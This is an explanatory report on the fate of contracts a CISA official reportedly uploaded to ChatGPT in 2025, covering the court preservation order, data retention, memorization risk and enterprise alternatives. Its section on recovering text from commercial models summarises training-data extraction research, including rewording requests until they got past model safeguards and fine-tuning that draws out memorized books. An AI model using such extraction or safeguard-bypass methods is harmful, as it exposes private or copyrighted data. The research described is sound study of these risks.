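OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to set aside newly deleted data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the data it set aside before that date.

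Nobody has said whether or when Gottumukkala deleted anything. The table applies the usual 30-day limit to several possible dates, assuming a personal account.

| What happened to the conversation | Latest date for the usual purge | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted on 15 July 2025 | 14 August 2025 | OpenAI had to keep it |
| Held as a Temporary Chat on 15 July 2025 | 14 August 2025 | OpenAI had to keep it |
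| Deleted on 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | OpenAI had to keep it |
| Deleted on 1 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 | Unclear, because the duty ended on 26 September |
| Deleted on 27 January 2026, when Politico published its story | 26 February 2026 | None, because the duty had ended |
| Never deleted | None | None, because the conversation simply stayed in the account |

The 1 September case depends on when OpenAI moved deleted chats into the separate store. If it moved them as soon as users deleted them, the chat was already in the store when the duty ended. If it waited until the purge was due, it may have purged the chat as usual.

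Lightcap described the stored material as "April–September 2025 user data", although the order dates only from mid-May. OpenAI may have kept chats that users deleted in April and that were still waiting to be purged when the order came. If so, it may also have kept the chats that were waiting in late September, but this is a lot to infer from one phrase. The uncertainty doesn't affect chats deleted by 26 August, because their 30 days ran out while OpenAI was still required to preserve data.

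The agreement has two exceptions. OpenAI no longer has to keep data from requests made within the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This exception depends on where the user was, so it would affect the CISA conversations only if Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT while travelling there. OpenAI must also keep preserving new data from accounts linked to a list of domains, most of them for news sites. The list has no US government domains, so registering with a CISA email address would not have prolonged the order's effect.

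### Whether the order covered attached files

Wang did not define "output log data" or mention attachments. The phrase most naturally describes a record of ChatGPT's replies, but both sides understood it to include users' questions too. In its brief of 23 May 2025, OpenAI described the publishers' request as one for "users' written prompts and outputs" and treated the order as covering the same material. The publishers had asked for chat logs containing "user queries paired with responses". An uploaded PDF does not fit either description very well.

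OpenAI used broader language in public. Lightcap wrote that the publishers wanted the company to retain "all user content", and OpenAI's privacy policy counted files as content. But he was writing to rally users against the order, so the court filings are the better guide to its scope, though they do not settle it.

The log might still contain some of a file's text, because OpenAI may record the passages ChatGPT took from the file in its record of the conversation. Outsiders cannot look this up in a technical manual. The publishers say OpenAI told them in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

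On the narrowest reading of the order, OpenAI had to keep the questions and answers about a contract but not the attached file. If the chat was deleted on 15 July, OpenAI could have purged the file by 14 August. But if Gottumukkala asked for a summary of the contract, the saved reply might still contain the supplier's name, the price and the main terms. On the broadest reading, OpenAI had to keep the original file as well.

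### Who can see the preserved data

OpenAI says it stores the data separately and that only "a small, audited OpenAI legal and security team" can access it. In October 2025 it added that it would not hand the data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". A later court order could override that position.

These limits are tighter than those for an ordinary chat, but they apply only to the preserved copy. If Gottumukkala never deleted the conversations, the usual access rules still applied to them.

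### The 20 million conversations

The publishers obtained a large number of ChatGPT conversations, which could suggest that their lawyers might have the CISA material. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify the whole sample and hand it over. OpenAI objected, but Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

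The sample cannot contain the CISA conversations because it ends more than seven months before July 2025. It consists of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A later filing by the publishers describes two collections that add up to the same total, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023, so it is too old to include the uploads. The public version of the filing does not clearly date the smaller one.

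The same filing refers to further material that OpenAI produced on 28 May 2026, but redactions hide its size and the dates it covers, so we can't rule out every set of logs in the case by date. Even if this material included chats from summer 2025, there is no reason to think that OpenAI picked Gottumukkala's.

In its brief of 10 December 2025 in the dispute over the 20 million chats, OpenAI said its de-identification process was not designed to remove information that is private but does not identify anyone, such as confidential source code or a proprietary trading strategy. The prices in a government contract would probably remain for the same reason. OpenAI had an interest in stressing this weakness because it was trying to avoid handing over the chats, but it had supported the point with two sworn declarations.

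OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January.

### The dispute over whether OpenAI complied

The dates in the table show what OpenAI was required to keep, but the publishers say it did not keep all of it. On 9 July 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In their joint motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing to do so after the order of 13 May.

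The publishers' most specific evidence is that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled chats, about 5%, because the originals had been deleted. The publishers say these deletions happened while the order was in force. But the sampling ran from August to December 2025, and the public text does not show how many of the deletions came before 26 September. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error.

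The publishers also claim that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be difficult and "took no steps to do so". They base this on sworn testimony by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who spoke for the company, but his answer is redacted. The claim appears to conflict with the October agreement, in which the publishers themselves referred to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". OpenAI also told the court ten days after the order that it was placing "certain" ChatGPT data in a separate database.

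The word "certain" could mean that the publishers were accusing OpenAI only of missing some deleted chats while keeping many others. OpenAI said in the same brief that preserving everything, for all users and products, would take months and require rebuilding parts of its data systems. If it did miss some chats, a conversation that Gottumukkala deleted in July or August might have been erased on schedule despite the order. The publishers' complaint, if correct, makes it somewhat less likely that the CISA material survived.

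### Whether OpenAI could find the conversations

The motion also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its data. OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. The company said that to find every chat mentioning the Times, it would first have to decompress billions of conversations.

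The publishers respond that OpenAI already had suitable tools. OpenAI's internal Project Giraffe studied how often its models reproduced text from their training data, and OpenAI had gathered and de-identified the 78 million conversations for this work by June 2023. This seriously weakens OpenAI's March 2025 statement that it had no existing tool for finding the publishers' material, but it does not prove that OpenAI could search its whole archive, which held more than 60 billion records by May 2025. OpenAI made a similar distinction that month when it argued that searching the last 30 days of chats was very different from searching everything.

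The CISA conversations should be much easier to find, because an investigator would search for one person's account rather than a phrase that could appear anywhere. OpenAI has told the court that it searched for accounts connected with the lawsuit, and later for accounts linked to the listed domains. If DHS knew which account Gottumukkala used, OpenAI could probably find any chats still in it. It might also be able to find his chats in the separate store of deleted chats, but that depends on how it organised those tables, which is not public.

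### Where the case stands

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its formal reply in August 2026, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that the publishers were presenting routine practices in a large lawsuit as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

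The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work, and to award them their legal costs. None of these penalties would require OpenAI to release or destroy the deleted data from summer 2025.

There appears to be no public ruling on the motion. In early November 2026, the main case was still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of it without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

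The October 2025 agreement set no date after which OpenAI may delete the preserved data, and no later order releasing the company from it is known. If OpenAI complied, a contract-related conversation that Gottumukkala deleted on 15 July 2025 would still be in the separate store in December 2026, almost 16 months after the normal deadline for purging it.

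## Whether an uploaded file can reach other people

A contract uploaded to ChatGPT could appear in other users' answers only if OpenAI later trained a model on the file and the model retained some of it. Language models can repeat long passages of their training text, but researchers most easily recover passages that appeared many times. A model is much less likely to reproduce a contract that appeared only once. Strangers could also have got hold of the files through a shared link, a stolen password or a fault in OpenAI's software, even if OpenAI never trained a model on them. There is no public report that any of this happened.

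### Why a chat does not pass straight to other users

A chat does not change the model's parameters, so another person who asks about CISA's suppliers a minute later gets an answer from a model unchanged by the file.

In March 2023, David C and Paul J, technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a model "does not (as of writing) automatically add information from queries to its model". But they warned that the company running the chatbot stores the queries and would "almost certainly" use them for development at some point, so its staff or contractors might read them and a later version of the model might incorporate them. The stored queries could also be hacked, leaked or accidentally published. They advised people not to put sensitive information into public chatbots.

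ChatGPT can now remember things from one chat to the next, but those memories do not carry over to other people's accounts. The NCSC's later guide, *AI and cyber security*, links to the 2023 post, and the centre does not seem to have revised its statement.

Politico's claim that an upload can help answer other users' prompts is therefore true only if it refers to training.

### The steps from an upload to a stranger's answer

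Surfacing, the appearance of one user's uploaded content in an answer to somebody else, takes at least five steps:

1. The conversation has to be eligible for training. Consumer chats were by default, but an opt-out or a Temporary Chat would have ended the process here.
2. OpenAI has to select it.
3. The text has to survive OpenAI's filtering.
4. The model has to memorize a passage, meaning that it stores the passage closely enough to reproduce it.
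5. Another user has to enter a prompt that draws the passage out.

Each step depends on the ones before it. The overall chance is the product of the five separate chances, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them.

Little is public about the second step, because OpenAI does not disclose how many of the eligible chats it uses. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among the company's sources and describes datasets of "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words). A 30-page contract might contain 20,000 tokens, or one fifty-millionth of a trillion-token dataset.

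That fraction is not the chance of memorization, and it could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. OpenAI may leave most chats out of training. It may also use chats mainly in later stages of training, where the datasets are much smaller and one file would make up a larger share.

At the third step, OpenAI's filters mainly target personal information, so most of a contract would probably pass through them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also describes a process that removes duplicate content "to reduce the risk of repeating training data". Removing duplicates helps if the same contract entered the dataset several times, but it would normally leave one copy.

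On the same page, OpenAI says that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain a subject without having memorized the textbook. The statement is true in that a model contains no document files that someone could open, but its parameters can encode a passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it word for word. Researchers have made commercial models do this many times, so OpenAI's statement does not rule out a model reproducing a contract.

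### What makes a model memorize a passage

A model does not always reproduce text it has memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as a model giving a training passage an unusually high probability, and extraction as a prompt making the model reproduce that passage.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

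P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(last token, given all the earlier ones)

These probabilities also depend on the prompt. If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a 99% chance, it will write the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. At 50%, which would still be good guessing, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. Researchers therefore usually treat an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as good evidence of memorization.

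The formula also shows how a model can memorize a passage but be so unlikely to produce it that nobody could ask often enough to see it. For books in the open model Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and Swanberg's team found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could sometimes indicate memorization, because comparable text the model had never seen had even lower probabilities.

The best-known measurements of what causes memorization are in Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They took passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, and gave the beginning of each one to GPT-Neo models that had trained on it. A passage counted as memorized if the model wrote the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things made this more likely:

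- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that had appeared only a few times in the Pile. The rate rose steadily with each multiplication of the number of copies, up to about 900.
- **Size.** A model with ten times as many parameters memorized a further 19 percentage points of the passages.
- **A longer lead-in.** The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after reading 50 tokens of the original and 65% after reading 450.

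These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. In a random sample, the largest model completed about 7% of passages, even when given the preceding 950 tokens. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2%, so some of the passages were easy to predict.

The researchers concluded that the fairly small models they studied rarely memorized text "inserted just once", but they expected larger models to memorize passages that appeared only a handful of times. There was already evidence that one document could be enough. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2 that each appeared in only one training document. A single document can repeat a passage many times, though, so some of these passages appeared more than once in the training data.

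Larger models do memorize more from a single reading. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes an experiment that further trained existing models on sets of 200 documents. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized fewer than 1% of the documents on average, even after six passes. Models with 70 billion parameters memorized roughly 5% after one pass, and two of them reached 47% and 67% after six. A model with 405 billion parameters learned more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, which surprised the researchers. But it could already reproduce more than 10% of a comparison set of Wikipedia pages before the experiment started, presumably because it had seen them in its original training.

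The 5% figure is the most worrying one for a contract that OpenAI used once in training, since its models may well have more than 70 billion parameters. But 5% is probably too high for ordinary training, because the experiment concentrated on a few chosen documents, while ordinary training would mix the contract with an enormous amount of other text.

Training methods also affect how much a model memorizes. *Memory Dial* (2026) tests a method that deliberately strengthens memorization. The paper measures how unexpected the end of each passage was to the model, with lower scores indicating stronger memorization. For passages that appeared exactly once in training, the score fell from 3.42 to 2.94 as the method's strength increased, a smaller effect than for repeated passages.

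An uploaded file's chance of reaching other people could depend heavily on the stage of training at which OpenAI uses chats. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) studies the later training of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published all its data. OLMo 2's first training stage used 22.4 terabytes of text. The three later stages, which taught it to follow instructions and give better answers, used 939,000, 378,000 and 29,900 examples. One contract would make up a far larger share of 29,900 examples than of terabytes of web pages. OpenAI has not published similar numbers for ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot work out what share the CISA files would have made up.

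### Recovering text from commercial models

Three groups of researchers have extracted some training text from the kinds of models the public uses, but that text was much easier for a model to memorize than an agency's contract would be.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. With simple prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of a 50-token passage copied from the web. They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model stop writing like a chatbot, and recovered more than 10,000 different training passages for $200. They told OpenAI about the weakness in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

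The longest passage was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. The model also reproduced a Bitcoin address and other random identifiers, which it could hardly have guessed. About 17% of the outputs the researchers checked for personal information contained some that the model had memorized. These results suggest that a model could also memorize and reproduce a contract number or an official's phone number, at least if the number appeared often enough in its training data.

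This experiment could not detect leaks from users' chats. The researchers identified training text by matching it against nine terabytes of web data, so they would not have recognised a passage from a private upload. They also searched the internet by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them. They could not tell from this search whether the other 344 were new writing or text from private sources.

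The second experiment ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025, just after the uploads. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). If that worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they had to try altered versions of the request until one got past the safeguards.

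Claude produced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, Gemini 76.8%, Grok 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. GPT-4.1 had written about 3,200 words of the original when it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result does not show how much of the rest it had memorized.

Most of the other books yielded far less. *The Duchess War*, a novel in a widely used collection of training data, failed at the first step with all four models. So did a novel published on 31 July 2025, which the researchers had included as a check because it came out after the models' training data ended.

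For the same reason, the models that people were already using could not have revealed the contracts. GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff was June 2024, more than a year before the uploads, so no prompt could have made that version reproduce them. Only a model that OpenAI trained or updated after the uploads could have learned anything from the files.

A third group changed the models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on chosen examples. OpenAI and other companies let customers do this to some models with their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) first tested an unmodified GPT-4o on 81 books and found no copied passage longer than 26 words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to turn plot summaries into full passages. The fine-tuned models reproduced exact passages, the longest over 460 words, from books that were not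 in the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text from other authors' books.

If a chatbot has memorized a contract, its refusal to recite the text might hide it without removing it. Someone might also be able to get the text out by describing the contract, even without knowing its wording.

Liu's group also reported that the modified models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but the evidence for this figure is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that it counts any match of five or more words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the excerpts, so they might have given away some of the wording. Cooper wrote that Liu's paper lacked the control tests needed to measure these problems. Liu and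 colleagues describe two controls, which they say put chance matches well below their results. But their own breakdown supports Cooper's objection to counting short matches. In the tests across different authors, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of at least 50.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are real and finds it "very plausible" that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of memorized text. But the long passages came from well-known books, and 80 of the 81 test books were in large pirated collections that AI developers are thought to have used. None of the three experiments tested a document uploaded by a user.

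### What ordinary questions bring out

Most people who use ChatGPT are not trying to extract its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models repeat training text without such attempts. They used three open models, generated 10,000 outputs for each type of prompt and searched the models' training data for matches. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data. Each range covers the combinations of model and dataset.

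| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close in subject to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The high figures for an empty prompt came mostly from software licences, computer code and templates. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a real document, the models reproduced its actual continuation in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs, mostly for documents that appeared several times in the data. The remaining long matches came from other documents.

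A model can reproduce text that appeared only once in its training data, though the chance for any particular document appears to be small. With no prompt, 6.6% of the outputs from a model called Comma contained a long passage of this kind. That figure counts any such passage from a dataset of about 464 billion tokens. If the passages were spread evenly over the dataset, a passage from a particular 20,000-token contract would appear in roughly one output in 350 million.

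That is only a rough illustration, because models memorize text unevenly and ChatGPT users don't normally send empty prompts. But so many people use ChatGPT that a fragment could appear somewhere even if the chance per answer were tiny. The person who received it would see perhaps 40 words of contract language, probably with no indication of their source.

Someone deliberately looking for the contract would have a better chance, particularly if they already had part of it. A losing bidder with an earlier draft, for example, could enter the text just before a missing price. A stranger who knew only that CISA had bought some software could not do this. Barmina and colleagues did not test prompts that mention a document's subject, title or author, which such a stranger would probably type. They also did not test chatbots, whose later training might make copying more or less common.

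Later training on other material may not remove what a model has memorized. One of the three models was a version of Comma that its developers had trained further, mostly on Danish text. When the researchers gave it the same document openings, 11.4% of its outputs contained long passages copied from the original data, compared with 13.6% for Comma. However, a third of the new training text came from the old dataset, which may have reinforced what the model had memorized.

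### Applying this to a contract

A government contract mixes standard clauses with details that may appear nowhere else. Agencies reuse many of the clauses, and the government publishes them, so some could have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data before Gottumukkala uploaded anything. The unusual details, such as a supplier's prices, might have reached OpenAI only through his chats.

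| Part of the file | How often a model would probably have seen it | What another user might get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clauses | Thousands of times, mainly in public documents | Long passages, but they would reveal nothing about this contract |
| Headings and forms | Many times | The layout, perhaps with invented details in the gaps |
| The description of the work | Once, unless the agency published it | Exact wording only rarely, or possibly the general idea |
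| Confidential prices and terms | Once, or a few times if several files repeated them | Exact figures only rarely, and hard to tell from guesses |

The text a model is most likely to reproduce is therefore the least sensitive. This fits the experiments, in which models often reproduced licences, templates and terms of service.

A model may be trained on the same text more than once, even if the file was uploaded only once. If Gottumukkala asked about the same contract in several chats, each could contain some of the same passages. He might also have uploaded several drafts, and OpenAI might go through a dataset more than once during training. OpenAI removes duplicates, which should reduce this repetition but might miss drafts that differ slightly. In the experiment with 70-billion-parameter models, the figure rose from 5% of the documents after one pass to about half after six.

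A model can also learn a fact without memorizing the sentence that contained it. *FictionalQA* (2025) studies this with invented documents, because a model cannot have read about their contents anywhere else. Before training, the models could complete almost none of the documents word for word. With enough repetition, the strongest models memorized the endings of all of them. For a period earlier in training, the models also got better at predicting invented documents they had not seen, which suggests that they were learning facts and style before they could recite the text.

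When Ahmed's group tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, the model copied no passage long enough to count, but its version of the opening contained the right characters and a similar sequence of events. A later model could similarly learn that a certain company monitors CISA's email without being able to quote the contract, and tests that look for exact copies would miss this.

A model would probably need more than one document to learn a fact. People have summarised and discussed the novel *A Game of Thrones* all over the internet, while a confidential contract may appear in only one document. There is little direct evidence on how well a large commercial model learns a fact it reads once, so this kind of learning is harder to assess than word-for-word copying.

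OpenAI's growing use of synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, makes it even harder to tell whether an uploaded file can reach other people. OpenAI does not say whether it bases any of this material on chats. If it does, a contract's contents could enter the next model in different words.

Anyone who asked ChatGPT about the contract would also have to judge whether the answer was true. Models can make up a plausible supplier or price, and GPT-4.1 wrote new scenes for *A Game of Thrones* in much the same style as the real ones. A competitor would need another way to check a figure before relying on it. A wrong or uncertain answer might still help someone who only needed a hint, but it would be much less useful than the file.

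### Routes that need no training

The chance that the contracts would surface depends on a long series of events inside OpenAI. Other people could have obtained them more directly from OpenAI's storage, whether or not the training setting was on.

ChatGPT lets users create a web link to a conversation so that others can read it. In the summer of 2025, users could also tick a box that let search engines find a shared chat. OpenAI withdrew this option around the end of July, after reporters found thousands of chats in Google's results. Some users evidently had not understood how public their chats would be.

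The CISA files could have reached other people this way only if Gottumukkala had created a link and then ticked the box, because uploading a document did neither. A shared page might not have included the attached file, but it would have shown ChatGPT's replies, which could reveal a contract's main terms if they included a detailed summary.

The search option was still available in mid-July, when CISA says he last used ChatGPT, but had probably been removed by the time Politico's sources say he uploaded the files in August. He could still have made an ordinary link then and sent it to someone. OpenAI lets users see and manage their shared links in the account's settings, so he or CISA could have checked quite easily. No public account of the incident mentions a shared link.

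A thief who logs in to someone's ChatGPT account can read the saved conversations and may be able to open the attached files. To get into Gottumukkala's account, a thief would have needed his password or access to a phone or computer on which he was already logged in. A second login check, such as a code sent to his phone, would have made a stolen password less useful.

Opting out of training doesn't protect against this, because the chats stay in the account. Deleting the chats does, even if a court order forces OpenAI to keep a separate copy, because the thief can see only the user's history. A Temporary Chat would also have left little to find. The risk therefore lasted as long as the chats stayed in the account, which could be much longer than CISA's "short-term" exception.

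As head of a cybersecurity agency, Gottumukkala was a more likely target for foreign intelligence services than most users, but there is no report that anyone broke into his ChatGPT account. The warnings that officials described to Politico were about files leaving CISA's network and would not have detected a later login from somewhere else.

A fault in OpenAI's systems could also show one person's data to another. In March 2023, a fault left hundreds of customers' information visible to others, according to the University of Manchester's *The risks, threats and solutions*. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history.

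ChatGPT automatically titles each conversation based on its subject, so a title alone could name a supplier or a project. Only a more serious fault that also exposed the conversation or its attachments could have revealed the contract itself. The 2023 fault happened more than two years before the uploads, so it could not have affected them. No similar fault involving the CISA files is publicly known.

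An attacker who broke into OpenAI's storage would have had access to much more. David C and Paul J warned that queries stored online might be hacked. This risk would apply to the preserved copies of deleted chats as well as to chats still in users' accounts.

These direct routes are more dangerous than training in one respect, because someone who opened the conversation or the stored file would get the complete, accurate text and Gottumukkala's questions about it, rather than a fragment that might be wrong. They are also easier to investigate, because OpenAI may have records of shared links, logins and access to its storage, while memorization leaves no comparable record of which answers drew on which file.

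### How anyone would know

By early December 2026, no published report had identified text from the contracts in a ChatGPT answer, a search result or a stranger's possession. But a user who saw part of an unpublished contract would probably not recognise it, and a spy who stole the files would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A claim that ChatGPT had revealed a contract would also need careful checking. If someone pastes part of a document into a chat and ChatGPT repeats it, the model has only copied the prompt. Short matches are unreliable evidence too. Cooper and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it wrote the next 10 tokens correctly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for passages it had never seen. For 50 tokens, Barmina and colleagues report rates of 0.74% for training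 passages and 0.02% for unseen ones. Contract language is formulaic, so even a longer match might mean little if it came from a standard clause.

DHS is better placed to find out because it has the originals. It could adapt the comparison that Cooper and Swanberg's team developed. Investigators would choose a distinctive passage from an uploaded contract, give a later model the text just before it and score how closely the model's continuation matches the passage. They would then do the same with similar passages from, say, 99 contracts that the model could not have seen.

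The result depends on how many of those 99 do as well as the uploaded contract:

p = (1 + number of unseen contracts that score at least as high) ÷ 100

If none of them scores as high, p is 1%, which would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the passage, provided the contracts were comparable and the investigators had not tried many passages until one worked. If 30 of them score as high, p is 31%, and the model is probably just good at predicting contracts.

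Even if the test found nothing, the model could have memorized part of the documents, because the test might have used the wrong passage or the wrong prompt. DHS would also have to run the test in a system approved for the documents, because every prompt would contain text from one of them.

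## What a business or government version would have changed

If Gottumukkala had uploaded the contracts to a business or government version of ChatGPT, OpenAI would not have trained on them by default, but it might still have kept them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had to preserve deleted chats from ChatGPT Team, a plan for small organisations, just as it did for personal accounts. Other versions kept the text off OpenAI's servers.

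### Not training on a file is different from not keeping it

By default, OpenAI does not train on content from Business (formerly Team), Enterprise and Edu accounts or from the API. An organisation can agree to share its data where OpenAI offers that option, but an employee cannot do so on its behalf. In a personal account, the employee controls the training setting.

The versions differ more in how long and where they keep data. The table compares them as of summer 2025, with later changes in the last column.

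| Version | Training by default | Who controls retention | Covered by the 2025 preservation order | Where the data sits | FedRAMP status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Yes | The user | Yes | Servers of OpenAI and its suppliers | None |
| Team (later Business) | No | Each user | Yes | OpenAI's service | None announced |
| Enterprise | No | The organisation's administrators | No | OpenAI's service | None in summer 2025; a separate government edition reached Moderate in 2026 |
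| Ordinary API | No | The customer, apart from OpenAI's 30-day logs | Yes | OpenAI's service and the customer's own software | None in summer 2025; Moderate in 2026 |
| API with zero data retention | No | The customer, because OpenAI stores nothing | No | The customer's own software; text only passes through OpenAI | Unclear for this option |
| ChatGPT Gov | Apparently no | The agency | Apparently not | The agency's own Microsoft Azure cloud | Depends on the Azure environment |
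| DHSChat | Apparently no | DHS | Apparently not | Federal networks, according to Politico | DHS approves its own systems |

A promise not to train on the files would not have been enough. If CISA had given Gottumukkala a ChatGPT Team account, OpenAI could not have trained on his uploads by default. But if he had uploaded a contract on 15 July and deleted the chat the same day, the court order would have stopped OpenAI from purging it in August. Much the same would have happened with a personal account that had training switched off.

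If the chat had been in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI could have deleted it on schedule. According to Lightcap, the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May 2025 that its order excluded Enterprise. That exemption depended on that order's terms, and OpenAI still reserves the right to keep deleted Enterprise chats when the law requires it.

### How each arrangement works

In an Enterprise workspace, the organisation's administrators decide how long OpenAI keeps conversations. If they chose 90 days, for example, a chat from 15 July would expire on 13 October even if the employee forgot to delete it, and OpenAI would normally remove it from its systems by 12 November.

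Enterprise also has a Compliance API, through which an organisation can collect records of its users' conversations. After the security alerts, CISA could have used such records to check which files Gottumukkala uploaded and what ChatGPT wrote about them, without relying on his recollection or asking OpenAI.

Short retention is not always right for a government agency, though. The National Archives later advised agencies to keep AI material as a federal record if they use it for official business or rely on it in a decision, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Agencies need not keep unused results that someone generated for personal convenience. An Enterprise administrator can set a retention period that fits these rules, but the owner of a personal account can delete the only copy the agency might have used.

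With the API, a customer's own program, rather than a ready-made chat page, sends text to OpenAI and receives the model's reply. OpenAI ordinarily removes this text from its logs after 30 days, but some API functions also store files or conversations for reuse. How long those remain depends on the function and the customer's settings.

Under a zero data retention agreement, a contract still reaches OpenAI's servers but stays there only while the model is processing it. If a user asks a second question about the contract, the customer's program has to send the relevant passages again. The agreement would have protected the CISA files from the preservation order because OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve.

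ChatGPT Gov gives the agency control over more of the system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that it is a front end, the part of the software people see and type into, which the agency installs and manages in its own Azure environment. The front end still has to send text to a model, but it can use one that Microsoft hosts in Azure. The agency then controls the conversation records, which are stored on hardware that Microsoft runs.

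DHSChat takes a similar approach with software the department built itself, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data*. In such a system, an employee uploads a document to the department's software, which sends the relevant text to a model through an API and shows the employee the reply.

The protection depends on where that API sends the text. If DHSChat used OpenAI's ordinary API, OpenAI would have kept passages from a contract in its logs for 30 days, and longer under the 2025 order. Politico reported that DHS configured the chatbot to keep documents from leaving federal networks, so it presumably uses a model running in cloud space that the department controls. It is unclear which company supplied the model in 2025.

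### What CISA could have used that summer

DHSChat was the most obvious alternative. It was seven months old by July 2025, and Murray reported in late June that it had just become available to everyone in the Coast Guard. The launch coverage does not list the ten DHS agencies in the original pilot, so CISA was not certain to be one of them. But DHS had just told staff to stop using commercial chatbots, and it would have been odd to leave its own cybersecurity agency without the replacement.

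DHSChat accepted FOUO documents, as well as CUI with "no special designations". If Gottumukkala had access, he could have asked it for the same summary or draft without sending an FOUO contract to OpenAI. ChatGPT may have been better at the task, but Politico's sources did not explain why he wanted it.

CISA could also have set up ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI had introduced in January 2025, or bought Enterprise. Either would have taken more work than opening a personal account. There is no public evidence that CISA tried to do either before the uploads.

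Federal agencies gained a cheap way to buy ChatGPT Enterprise in the first week of August, while, according to officials, CISA's sensors were raising alerts. On 5 August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, added ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its main purchasing schedule, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies can buy ChatGPT for $1 through GSA deal*. The next day, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could get a year of Enterprise for $1.

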